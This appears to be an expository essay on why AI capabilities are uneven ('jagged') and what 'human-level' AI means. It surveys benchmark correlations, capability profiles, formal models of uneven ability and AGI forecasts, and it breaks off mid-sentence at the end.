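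Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a single number predicts a model's scores very well, which would not happen if abilities were unrelated. It also finds that the first principal component of the same data accounts for about half the variation. That is less than 75%, but this analysis used a different selection of benchmarks and filled in many missing scores with estimates. The benchmarks' weights on this component were all positive and fairly even. The largest was 0.30, for graduate-level science questions, and the hardest tier of the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark had a weight of 0.19.

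The second component was barely distinguishable from the components of random data. It gave positive weights to tests of carrying out tasks on a computer, and negative weights to tests of image and video understanding and of the hardest mathematics. The author couldn't make sense of this pattern until a colleague pointed out that it described Anthropic's models. The five highest-scoring models on the component were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

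A later analysis, Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), calculated separate indices for software engineering and mathematics. Most generations of Claude were better at software engineering than their general index predicted, and worse at mathematics. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were both within one point of their general index.

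These results provide little direct evidence about arithmetic, because none of the heavily weighted benchmarks consists of bare sums. They also cover only language models. Pocket calculators and chess programs cannot take the tests, and including them would ruin the correlations. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may score low on the index even if it is very capable in its own field.

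### Why the scores would correlate anyway

Shoe size and vocabulary would correlate strongly among children aged 5 to 15, because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Benchmark scores can correlate for a similar reason. Newer models generally have more computing power behind them and do better at nearly everything, so scores on almost any two benchmarks will correlate if both cover many years of models.

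Epoch AI warns that its figures depend on which models each benchmark covers. One benchmark covers models from 2019 to 2025, and practically any test would rank models released that far apart in the same order. Another covers only models released since December 2024, which differ less, so it may well rank some of them differently from other benchmarks. It would be fairer to compare models of the same age that took the same amount of computing power to train, but there are few of them.

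Models of the same age also resemble each other because companies build them in similar ways. Companies use the same general type of network, train it on much of the same public text, and then train it further on conversation, programming and mathematics. If every company improves the same five skills each year, those skills will correlate across models even if improving one does not improve the others.

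Epoch AI calls the two possible explanations "deep" and "contingent". If the general factor is deep, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and a developer who raises it improves everything. If it is contingent, the abilities are separate, and developers work on each one because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores look much the same either way. The article takes Claude's profile as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic concentrated on programming and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

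If the general factor is deep, arithmetic should improve along with everything else, and so should the skills a model needs to copy itself across a network. If it is contingent, arithmetic will still improve, because customers want it. But hardly any customer wants a model that copies itself, so that ability might lag unless it depends on skills such as programming that developers are improving anyway.

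### How uneven are individual models?

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues introduced the word "jagged" to this subject in 2023, in a study of 758 management consultants, some of whom were given GPT-4. On tasks that suited the model, consultants with access did more work, faster and better. On another task that looked about as hard, they were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer than consultants without it. The researchers called the boundary between the two kinds of task a "jagged technological frontier". In 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy applied the term "jagged intelligence" to the models themselves, noting for example that they could solve complex mathematical problems and still get wrong which of 9.11 and 9.9 is bigger.

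Hendrycks and colleagues' *A Definition of AGI* found similarly mixed scores for the six abilities besides the four reported earlier (mathematics, reasoning, memory storage and speed).

| Ability (of 10 points) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
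| Hearing | 0 | 6 |

The correlation between GPT-4's and GPT-5's scores across the ten abilities is about 0.6, so the two models had roughly the same strengths and weaknesses. GPT-5's total score was more than double GPT-4's, but its scores were slightly more spread out. On-the-spot reasoning rose by seven points and mathematics by six, while memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not rise. Two models from one company are a small sample.

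*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) measured profiles in more detail. The researchers collected 19,535 questions from 22 existing benchmarks. Two language models rated how much of each mental capability every question required, from 0 (none) to 5 (a level that few people would reach). The researchers combined capabilities that tended to occur in the same questions, which left eight. They then gave the questions to six AI systems from Google and OpenAI, and estimated each system's level at each capability from which questions it got right.

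The estimate works like a high-jump record. If a system usually passes questions that need little planning and fails those that need a lot, the height at which it starts to fail gives its level of planning. Most questions need several capabilities, so the statistical model has to work out which one was responsible for a failure. It assumes that the weakest relevant capability matters most. These are the averages for the six systems:

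| Capability | Estimated level | Correct answers where it was needed |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 5.6 | 59% |
| Social understanding | 4.1 | 65% |
| Language | 4.0 | 59% |
| Integrating information | 3.7 | 59% |
| Memory for events | 3.2 | 56% |
| Planning actions | 2.0 | 57% |
| Reasoning about means and ends | 1.2 | 57% |
| Keeping track of unseen objects | 0.3 | 46% |

Scores differed much more between capabilities than between systems, whose overall averages ranged only from about 2.6 to 3.7. All six systems had similar strengths and weaknesses. The strongest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 4.3 at planning, against 2.4 for the next best, but it was still weak at reasoning about objects.

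The middle column probably makes the profiles look more uneven than they are. Prunty and colleagues say that a level-4 demand on one capability isn't necessarily equal to a level-4 demand on another, so a level of 5.6 for knowledge and 0.3 for unseen objects are not quite on the same scale. The percentages of correct answers differ far less. The estimate for unseen objects was also hard to separate from the others. The finding that the six systems' profiles have a similar shape is firmer, because it compares each capability only with itself across systems. But four of the six were small or older models, and none was among the strongest of late 2026.

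Unevenness also appears within a single subject. Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, asked 30 versions of 19 models to propose as many ideas as they could for each of 155 scientific questions, such as how to detect a new force of nature. A model continued until an idea was incoherent or too close to one it had already given. The models' scores correlated at 0.76 with their scores on a similar test of general creativity, which leaves about 42% of the variation in either score unexplained by the other, even though the two tasks are so alike.

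Stronger models also varied more from question to question. They produced many ideas for some questions and few for others, while weak models produced few for every question. Mathur and colleagues regard this as a sign that progress is uneven. Some of the extra variation could come from the higher averages themselves, since a model that averages three ideas can fall at most three below its average, while one that averages thirty can fall much further.

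In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was nearly perfect at mathematics that few people can do, but well short of perfect at games that people can solve without training. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems that most mathematicians could not solve outside their own fields. The games are in ARC-AGI-3, a test run by the ARC Prize Foundation. They come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the aim by trying things. People can solve every one of them. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the standard set-up. This is not simply the share of games solved, because the score also depends on how many moves the player wastes.

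### Level and shape

An imaginary example shows why a strong general factor doesn't rule out uneven profiles. Three models and a typical adult take tests of three abilities:

| Test | Model A | Model B | Model C | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 40% | 60% | 80% | 30% |
| Programming | 30% | 50% | 70% | 10% |
| Unfamiliar puzzles | 5% | 25% | 45% | 95% |

Model B beats Model A by 20 points on every test, and Model C beats Model B by 20 points on every test. Every pair of tests therefore has a correlation of exactly 1 across the models, and one component accounts for all the variation. But every model scores 35 points lower on puzzles than on science. The correlations don't reflect this gap because they only measure whether models that are above average on one test are also above average on another. All the models can therefore do well on one test and badly on another even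 when the two tests correlate perfectly.

The low percentage for puzzles is evidence of a weakness only because the adult's results show that the puzzles are not harder for people. Adding the adult to the analysis as a fourth test-taker lowers the correlation between science and puzzles from 1 to about −0.3. So a general factor found among language models describes how those models differ from one another, and may not describe how they differ from people.

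In the example, all three abilities improve at the same rate. A better Model D might get 100% on science, 90% on programming and 65% on puzzles. It could not score any higher on the science test, so its profile would look flatter even though its ability in science might still be growing. A narrowing gap between two benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a profile has become more even.

Something similar may hold for how reliably models finish long tasks. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, used measurements by the research organisation METR of how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate falls to 80% and then to 50%. If a model had the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, the first length would be this fraction of the second:

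ln(0.8) ÷ ln(0.5) = 0.32

The ratio of the task length completed 80% of the time to the length completed 50% of the time was about 0.3 for models up to GPT-3.5. It has been about 0.2 from GPT-4 onwards, which means that later models succeed more often on long tasks than they would if their chance of failure were constant throughout a task. The ratio for people was about 0.04. Suppose a person and two models each complete one-hour tasks 80% of the time. The model with a constant chance of failure would fall to 50% on tasks of about three hours, the more recent model on tasks of five hours, and the person on tasks of 25 hours.

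Between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Mythos, the length of task a model completes half the time grew 240-fold, from 4 minutes to 16 hours, but the ratio hardly changed. Mineault and colleagues think that models make fewer errors at each step but still lack people's ability to notice a problem and recover from it. The comparison with people is less certain than the comparison between models, because it rests on two measurements, a 50% success rate at about 90 minutes and a 20% rate at 16 hours, and some of the people may have given up out of boredom.

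### Why some abilities lag

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that programmers could get adult performance from a machine on intelligence tests or at draughts, but not a one-year-old's skill at seeing and moving about. The tendency for computers to do well at what people find hard, and vice versa, became known as Moravec's paradox, and arithmetic is an extreme example. He argued that perception and movement had evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so people do them without effort and don't notice how complicated they are. Abstract reasoning, in his view, is recent, and people find it hard because they are not very good at it.

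The paradox fits GPT-4, which got no points for vision and eight for general knowledge. But it doesn't explain why language models are very good at conversation, which people also find easy. The paradox may also partly reflect which tasks get attention, because nobody is surprised when a task is easy for both people and machines, or hard for both.

The amount of training data better explains AI systems' skill at conversation. The internet contains a great deal of writing but far fewer records of what people looked at, noticed or tried while working with their hands. Mineault and colleagues argue that thinking is also poorly recorded, because text gives the results of thought but usually leaves out how the writer noticed a mistake, changed approach or decided that a problem was too hard. They call such abilities "cognitive dark matter" because the abilities affect behaviour but are hard to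 infer from it.

Their example is a small web application for practising chess endgames that the player should be able to win in one move. They asked three leading models of late 2025 to build it, ten times each, and none could do so reliably. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code for a board with movable pieces, then put impossible positions on it. In one case it was White's turn although Black was already in check. The model had already loaded a chess library that could have been used to check the positions. A novice programmer might have struggled with the movable pieces but would probably have tried out the endgames.

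Mineault and colleagues also examined the 37 benchmarks in the launch documents of Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, using a language model to classify the abilities each one measured. Nearly all tested abilities in which AI had made partial progress, such as planning and logic. Very few tested flexibility, social reasoning or other abilities that researchers had hardly explored. This shows that data and measurement are scarce where models are weak, but not that the scarcity causes the weakness. The team proposes to test whether it does by recording around 500 hours of people's brain activity during suitable tasks and training models on the recordings.

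Some abilities are also easier to train because a computer can check the answers. A model tries a problem many times, a program marks each attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. This works for mathematics with definite answers and for code that can be tested. It is much harder for jokes, business strategy or tact, because people have to judge the results and may disagree. Arithmetic is the easiest case, since a program can generate as many sums as needed and mark them instantly.

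Other gaps come from the design of the model. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories because its weights do not change while people use it, so it keeps nothing from a conversation unless other software saves it. Training it on more text would not change that. Developers can have a model keep notes in a file, which helps with memory roughly as a calculator helps with arithmetic.

Finally, developers have limited computing power and staff, and they don't divide them equally. Anthropic, for example, concentrates on programming. Two recent papers try to express such ideas mathematically.

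### Two formal models of uneven ability

The economist Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, imagines all possible tasks laid out along a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI knows the right answers at certain points scattered at random. Between them it has to estimate, and the correct answer wanders unpredictably from one known point to the next. For a task at position x, between known points at a and b, the expected squared error of the best possible estimate is:

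error = (x − a) × (b − x) ÷ (b − a)

The error is zero at the known points and greatest halfway between them. At the midpoint, it is 0.5 for a gap 2 units long and 2 for a gap 8 units long. Two tasks that look alike can therefore have very different errors if only one is close to a known point.

Users also encounter long gaps more often than the average gap length suggests. If half the gaps are 2 units long and half are 8, the average length is 5. But 80% of the line lies in long gaps, so the gap around a randomly chosen task averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 units.

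In this model, making an AI bigger means packing the known points more densely. With twice as many points, the gaps shrink to 1 and 4 units, and the errors at their midpoints shrink to 0.25 and 1. Every error halves, but performance remains just as uneven, because the larger midpoint error is still four times the smaller and 80% of tasks still fall in the long gaps.

This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that new knowledge arrives evenly along the line. A developer who could see the long gaps would put new points there first, which would make the profile more even. Gans chose the assumptions to keep the mathematics manageable, not to describe literally how a language model works. Someone would still have to show that real models' errors are distributed this way.

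Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, start from training instead. A change to the model's weights that reduces its mistakes on the training data can improve some abilities more than others. Shu and Wei define each ability's share of the total effort by how much such changes improve it, and measure unevenness as the variance of the gains (the average squared distance from the mean gain).

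In a simplified version, suppose a developer divides 100 units of effort, each worth one point, among three abilities, which receive 60, 30 and 10 units. The best and worst abilities end up 50 points apart. If the developer doubles the effort without changing the shares, the gains become 120, 60 and 20 and the difference grows to 100, so more training alone increases the absolute differences.

The result changes if abilities help one another. Suppose each unit spent on one ability also gives half a point to each of the others. The original 100 units now produce gains of 80, 65 and 55, so all three abilities improve more than before, and the gap between the largest and smallest gains shrinks to 25 points. If each unit gave the others a full point, all three abilities would gain 100 points however the developer divided the effort. Shu and Wei call this effect coupling. The general factor would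 be deep if coupling were strong and contingent if there were none.

The paper assumes that training never makes any ability worse and that each ability's gain per unit of effort stays within fixed limits. These assumptions don't seem to be enough for its main proof, that unequal effort must produce unequal gains. An ability that received half as much effort as another, but at a stage when effort was twice as productive, would gain just as much. The result holds if effort is equally productive throughout training.

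Shu and Wei make five predictions but do not report testing any of them. One is that unequal effort early in training should predict later unevenness better than model size does. Another is that adding a separate training goal for a neglected ability should revive it. They also expect that forcing a more equal division of effort would somewhat reduce performance at the model's best tasks. To test any of this, researchers would have to decide what counts as a separate ability, and Shu and Wei admit that there is no single right way to do so. Most importantly, they do not estimate how strong coupling is in real models.

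### Will the gaps last?

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026) that language models perform unevenly because of something basic in how they learn. A person's skill at one task is a fair guide to their skill at similar ones, but a model can answer a question correctly and then fail when the same question is worded differently. She thinks this may be because what models learn is tied too closely to their training examples. She cites tests by researchers at Apple that added irrelevant details to simple word problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are rather small. The answer is 190, because the size of the kiwis doesn't affect the count. All the models tested did substantially worse when such details were added.

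Mitchell also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". His view carries some weight because he has been a leading believer in training ever larger networks. But it is an expert's judgement rather than a measurement, and companies have released several generations of models since the Apple tests.

The best evidence against lasting gaps is how quickly some have closed. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026, revised in April) reports that the best score of any leading model was 0.5% when the test was released. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% at the beginning of September. Anyone who took the March score as proof that language models could not handle unfamiliar situations would have had to reconsider within six months.

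If models generalise weakly, any particular gap may still close, but closing it will do little to close the others, and new gaps will keep turning up where nobody has trained the model. The history of the ARC tests partly fits this. By early 2026 the best models scored 98% on the first version, made of visual puzzles, but almost nothing on the new games. However, the designers look for tasks that people can do and models can't, and such tasks attract attention when found. Tests chosen this way would make models look weak at generalising even if the number of remaining gaps was falling fast.

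The formula behind the Capabilities Index offers a rough check on whether general improvement closed the gap in ARC-AGI-3 or developers trained for it. Epoch AI finds that the best models' index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or 7 points in six months. For general improvement alone to lift the ARC-AGI-3 score from 0.5% to 62.7% in that time, the benchmark's steepness, a, would have to be about 0.8. FrontierMath Tier 4 went from about 5% to 97.6% in 14 months, which requires a steepness of only about 0.4. So if the two benchmarks are equally steep, the ARC-AGI-3 score rose about twice as fast as general improvement would suggest.

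This is weak evidence of targeted work. Benchmarks differ in how sharply scores rise as models improve, and a score that penalises wasted moves could stay near zero until a model becomes fairly good and then climb quickly. Epoch AI also corrected and reduced the set of FrontierMath problems during those 14 months. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps its scoring games private, so models probably did not memorise them, but a developer could train a model on thousands of similar games.

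The software around the model also made a large difference. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard set-up and, on the same day and with the same weights, 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context during a game. Much of what looked like an inability to learn new rules may therefore have been difficulty keeping track of a long game. The foundation compares models using scores from the standard set-up because it is the same for every model.

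Epoch AI suggests testing this more directly by measuring something unusual that developers could not have trained for and checking whether models with a higher general index do better at it. If they do, the general factor is at least partly deep, and gaps should continue to close without special effort. If they don't, developers will have to pay for each improvement separately, and gaps will remain where nobody thinks the improvement is worth the money. The test is hard to carry out because companies do not publish everything that went into training, so outsiders can't be sure which tasks are unusual for a model.

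## What does "human-level" mean for a machine with uneven abilities?

Machines are better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so anyone who calls a whole machine "human-level" must be using some rule to combine its scores into one verdict. People seldom state their rule, and the same machine can be human-level under one rule and not under another.

### One profile, several verdicts

Researchers could score a machine on five abilities by comparing its speed with that of a typical person doing work of the same quality. The person scores 1 on each, so a machine that scores 3 does in one hour what takes the person three hours.

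| Ability | Machine's score |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1,000 |
| Recall | 50 |
| Programming | 3 |
| Learning on the job | 0.4 |
| Handling objects | 0.2 |

The most familiar rule is to take the average:

(1,000 + 50 + 3 + 0.4 + 0.2) ÷ 5 ≈ 211

This puts the machine hundreds of times above a person, but nearly all of the total comes from arithmetic. A pocket calculator that scored 1,000 at arithmetic and zero at everything else would average 200.

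The average also depends on whose speed counts as 1. The machine averages 211 when the person's speed counts as 1. If the machine's speed counts as 1 instead, the person scores 0.001, 0.02, 0.33, 2.5 and 5, which averages about 1.6, so the person comes out ahead.

The geometric mean avoids this contradiction. It multiplies the five scores and takes the fifth root:

(1,000 × 50 × 3 × 0.4 × 0.2)^(1/5) = 12,000^(1/5) ≈ 6.5

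Measured against the machine, the person scores 1 ÷ 6.5, so the two calculations agree. The calculator scores zero, because a single zero makes the whole product zero. But under this rule, doubling any ability makes up for halving any other. If the machine became twice as fast at arithmetic and half as fast at handling objects, its score would stay the same, although many people would notice the slower handling and hardly any would notice the faster arithmetic.

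A stricter rule takes the lowest score, 0.2, which puts the machine well below human level. Anyone who claims that a machine can do everything a person can do is using this rule.

A particular job can give yet another verdict. Suppose a job takes a person five hours, one for each ability. The machine needs:

1/1,000 + 1/50 + 1/3 + 1/0.4 + 1/0.2 ≈ 7.9 hours

The machine is slower than the person overall, even though it is far faster at arithmetic. Making its arithmetic a million times faster than a person's would save less than four seconds, while doubling its speed at handling objects would save two and a half hours. If the machine did the first three parts and the person did the other two, they would finish in under two and a half hours. So whether the machine counts as human-level also depends on whether it has to work alone.

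Setting people at 1 also involves an unstated choice of which people, because people differ in ability. *Superhuman isn't well specified* gives chess as an easy case. An average serious player has a rating of about 1500, the best human 2837 and the best programs about 3700, so the programs are superhuman by any standard. The paper contrasts this with CheXNet, a program for detecting pneumonia in X-rays, which beat three of the four radiologists in a 2017 comparison. That made it better than most specialists, but not superhuman in the sense of beating the best.

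Cost matters as well. Katja Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, points out that a machine that matches a person regardless of price might arrive years before one that does so for a person's wage. If the imaginary machine programs three times as fast as a person but costs ten times as much per hour, each program costs more than three times as much, and an employer might reasonably say the machine hasn't reached human level.

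### Matching people at everything

Now suppose every ability grows fivefold. The machine matches people at handling objects, its weakest ability, and scores 5,000, 250, 15 and 2 on the others. By the time it is human-level under the strictest rule, it is far ahead of people in most of the listed abilities.

Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, argues that because skills develop at different rates, a machine with the full set of human skills will be well past the human level at many of them, such as arithmetic. An article by AI Impacts (2014) likewise concludes that the first machine to match people at every skill may seem more "very super-human" than "human-level".

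Bostrom treats human-level AI as a stage that comes before superintelligence. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he asked how quickly superintelligence would follow once human-level AI existed. In *Superintelligence*, he describes a machine that reaches "approximate parity" with people and only later goes far beyond them. If "human-level" means matching people at every skill, there may be no such stage of rough equality.

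However, the machine that scores 5,000, 250, 15, 2 and 1 would not count as superintelligent by Bostrom's definition either. He requires a mind to greatly exceed people in virtually all domains of interest, and this machine is no better than people at handling objects, so its weakest abilities would still have to improve a lot.

### Does the argument need equal growth?

Assuming that every ability grows fivefold keeps the arithmetic simple, but the argument holds with much less improvement. If developers improved only the two weak abilities until they reached 1, the profile would be 1,000, 50, 3, 1 and 1. The machine would still beat people at three of the five abilities and match them at the other two.

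If a machine's weak abilities improve more slowly than its strong ones, the gap between them grows. Suppose programming improves at three times the exponential rate of handling objects. While handling objects improves fivefold, programming improves 5³ = 125-fold, from 3 to 375. The first machine to match people at every ability will therefore be more lopsided the more slowly its last ability catches up.

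The word "most" is less secure because it depends on how someone divides the abilities. Splitting "handling objects" into folding laundry, tying shoelaces, cooking and twenty other skills would make arithmetic a small part of the list. But the machine would be unlikely to reach human level at all these skills at the same time, so it would probably be better than humans at many of them by the time it matched humans at the last one.

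Multiples like "fivefold" also don't suit every skill. In chess, a machine rated 3700 is 863 points above a human rated 2837, which means the human should expect less than 1% of the available score in a long match. The ratio of the two ratings, about 1.3, isn't a useful measure of how much better the machine is. The argument still works with such a scale because it needs only an order from worse to better, but "far ahead" has to be defined for each skill.

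### Might people already be near the ceiling?

The argument would fail for any skill at which people are already nearly as good as possible. Two adults who know noughts and crosses always draw, and no machine, however intelligent, could do better against them.

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly suggests that this might be true of intelligence more widely. He argues that every physical quantity seems to have a limit, so intelligence probably does too, and asks why people couldn't already be at or near that limit.

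Sotala points out in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* that, for many kinds of prediction, looking further ahead requires exponentially more measurements. If each extra day of a weather forecast took ten times as many, for example, a machine with a thousand times as much data could forecast only three days further ahead. A mind might therefore think a thousand times faster than people and be only slightly better at predicting what they will do next. But Sotala notes that the existence of a limit is no reason to think that people are near it.

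Where anyone has been able to check, people have often turned out to perform far below what is possible. Pocket calculators far outperform them at arithmetic. In chess, Deep Blue's estimated rating when it beat Kasparov was about 2850, level with the best humans, and programs have since gained about 850 points. Arithmetic and chess have clear rules, though, and there may be less room for improvement in tasks such as predicting elections or comforting a friend. A machine that at least matches people at every task might be only slightly better than them at these.

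### Do abilities trade off against each other?

A trade-off is more damaging, because improving the weak abilities could weaken the strong ones. Kelly thinks all minds obey the engineers' maxim that nobody can optimise everything at once. He compares a general mind to a Swiss army knife, which does many jobs but none very well. He also observes that after 200 years of industry, no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task, although there are machines that beat people at running, lifting and cutting.

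The philosopher Stuart Armstrong worked out a version of this idea in a 2014 post, *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*. He imagines three kinds of intelligence (social, spatial and scientific), each on a scale from 0 to 100, and supposes that a machine's power is the product of the three. He then asks what would follow if these three profiles took equal effort to build:

| Profile | Average | Power (product) | Minimum |
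|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 20, 20, 5 | 15 | 2,000 | 5 |
| 100, 5, 5 | 37 | 2,500 | 5 |

Multiplying the scores penalises weaknesses, but the specialist still has the most power. The generalist has the most only under the minimum rule. Armstrong also supposes that specialists might combine badly, so that joining a mind with scores of 100, 5 and 5 to one with scores of 5, 100 and 5 gives only 21, 21 and 5. The combined mind's power is 2,205, less than the 2,500 each had alone.

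The numbers are invented, and Armstrong says he is still convinced that general intelligence is possible. He suggests that, for a given amount of effort, the most powerful machine people can build might have a bare minimum of general ability and one overwhelming strength. If so, the first machines to surpass people in power may be far from matching them at every task.

A commenter on the post replied that people had specialised in chemical engineering and programming before evolution produced any animal specialised for those jobs. That would be surprising if general minds were poor at learning specialised skills. Armstrong accepted that people are extremely successful, and took this to show that a minimum of understanding and planning can achieve a lot. He added that human society had taken a long time to build its present power.

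Recent progress in AI is also evidence against a severe trade-off. The system that nearly completed the hardest tier of FrontierMath was a general language model, and successive models have improved at mathematics, programming and writing together. Giving a model a calculator need not weaken its other abilities. Trade-offs do exist when computing power is fixed, because training a model longer on one subject leaves less for another. But this would slow improvement in the weak abilities more than it would reduce the strong ones, unless a developer had to make the machine smaller or cheaper to bring the weak ones up.

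Developers might also never try to match people at everything. AI Impacts gives the example that if a few customers insist on human waiters, AI could take over almost all other work without meeting a test that covers every job. It therefore warns that some predictions about "human-level" AI may come true before such AI technically exists by the strictest definition.

### The case against a single scale

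Kelly's deeper objection is that intelligence has no single dimension along which a machine could pass people. He compares the usual picture of intelligence to the old ladder of life, with humans on the top rung. Biologists now draw evolution as a branching tree, in which all living species have been evolving for the same length of time. He challenges readers to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which few people could do, but it is very bad at many other tasks.

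Kelly concludes from this that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, and that AI will be different from people but not above them. The first conclusion goes too far. An octopus and a squirrel may have no clear order, but other pairs can still have one, just as some cars are better than others in every respect a driver cares about. Kelly also wrote in 2017 that he could find no measure on which AI's performance, as opposed to the resources going into it, was growing exponentially. METR's measure of how long a task models can complete has since grown exponentially for several years, although it covers only certain kinds of work.

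The philosopher Susan Schneider argues that AI need not pass through a humanlike stage on the way to something greater. Her paper "The Global Brain Argument", which Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss, describes current chatbots as "savant" systems, which surpass people in some areas and fall far below them in others. The strict definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) requires a system to be indistinguishable from a normal person at ordinary mental tasks. To meet it, developers would have to fix all of a savant system's weaknesses and also make the system worse at the things it does better than people. Someone who waits for a humanlike machine before worrying about superintelligence could therefore get no warning.

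This is close to the argument from the five scores, but a supporter of a single scale can accept it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel illustrate that position with a mountain, where everyone who climbs it passes the three-quarter mark, though not necessarily by the same path. Similarly, a machine could pass the human level overall without ever having a human pattern of strengths. They reject even this view, because they don't think intelligence has a well-defined summit or three-quarter mark.

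They prefer to ask how *familiar* an intelligence is, meaning how closely it resembles ours. Part of the appeal of this question is that it doesn't require ranking one mind above another. An intelligence can be outwardly familiar, if it acts as people do, or inwardly familiar, if it works by the same mechanisms. Turing's game tests only outward familiarity, and only in conversation. Dogs are more familiar than octopuses, and AI is stranger than either because it shares neither our evolution nor our bodily needs. They call AI "strange intelligence" and expect it to combine superhuman insight with mistakes that few people would make, sometimes within the same subject.

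### What odd errors and single successes show

Chilson and Schwitzgebel illustrate their view with programs that label photographs. Researchers can change an image so slightly that people see no difference, yet the programs give it a completely wrong label. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that the programs had learned to recognise objects partly by real features of the images that people can't see, and were responding consistently to those features. Critics have taken the mistakes as proof that the programs never understood what they were labelling, but optical illusions fool people just as reliably, and nobody treats them as evidence that people lack general intelligence.

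They conclude that neither a bizarre failure nor one impressive result, such as a high score on an IQ test, is enough by itself to show whether a machine has broad ability. In people, an IQ score may indicate other abilities, but the same need not be true of machines.

Whether one failure counts against a claim of human-level ability depends on the claim. A single task that a machine can't do refutes the claim that it matches people at *every* task. The same failure hardly affects the claim that the machine can reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of situations, though failures across dozens of unrelated tasks would weaken it. An odd error can also matter a great deal for one particular use. If a program misreads one type of X-ray, the breadth of its abilities shouldn't matter to a hospital.

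The second half is probably too strong for comparisons among language models. The typical correlation between two benchmarks is 0.73, so one score predicts about half the variation in the other (0.73² ≈ 0.53). A model's score on a science test therefore helps predict how it will rank among other models at programming, though it is much less useful for predicting how the model compares with people.

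### When a single ranking still works

Some rankings don't depend on weights at all. If profile A is higher than profile B in every ability, A gets the higher total however anyone weights them:

total for A − total for B = w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + …

Here each weight w is zero or more, and at least one is above zero. Every difference in brackets is positive, so the sum is too. The geometric mean and the minimum also rank A first. The five-ability machine therefore ranks higher after its growth than before, however much weight arithmetic is given.

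This reply is useful when a new model improves on an old one at everything that matters to the user. It also explains why matching people at everything is a significant threshold. A machine that is at least equal to people at every ability and better at some can't rank below them under any weighting.

It doesn't help in mixed cases, such as comparing the original machine with a person, and these become more common as the list of abilities grows. If two minds were equally likely to win at each ability, independently, one or the other would win at all five about 6% of the time and at all twenty about once in half a million. If abilities rise together, one mind is much more likely to win at all of them. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel could always add another environment, such as a desert with no power supply, where a server running a language model is useless and a person can still walk.

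Even in a mixed case, people may not need to agree on exact weights. One could score the original machine with a geometric mean, dividing part of the weight equally between its two weak abilities and the rest equally among its three strong ones. The machine then scores higher than a person unless the weak abilities together get more than about 76% of the weight. Someone who gave them 30% and someone who gave them 60% would both rank the machine above a person. They would still have to agree on the list of abilities and on using the geometric mean.

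A general factor supports a rough scale for a different reason. The comments on Armstrong's post include an argument about a "sports quotient". A fit person will beat someone with a bad leg at almost any sport, so a single number for athletic ability would predict a good deal. But Olympic athletes have very different bodies, each suited to a particular event, and a very heavy person may win at wrestling but lose at nearly everything else. The number works less well for choosing an Olympic gymnast than for comparing ordinary people across common sports.

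A capability index for language models has similar uses and limits. A buyer can use it to judge which of two models is probably better at a task that neither has been tested on, provided the task resembles those in the index. It can't be used to rank a model against people, because their strengths follow a different pattern. *Taboo "human-level intelligence"*, an online discussion, includes a proposal to drop the term for this reason and a reply defending it for hypothetical systems that are neither obviously above nor obviously below people in broad ability. The reply allows that such systems may never exist.

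### Why forecasts of AGI are decades apart

Forecasters have to choose a rule before they can give a date, and their rules differ in almost every respect discussed here. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a demanding rule. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour. This is nearly the minimum rule, applied only to non-physical work.

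The institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

On the forecasting site Metaculus, where anyone can make predictions, the median date for "weakly general" AI in 2026 was September 2027. An early version of the question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, sets out four tests for a single system:

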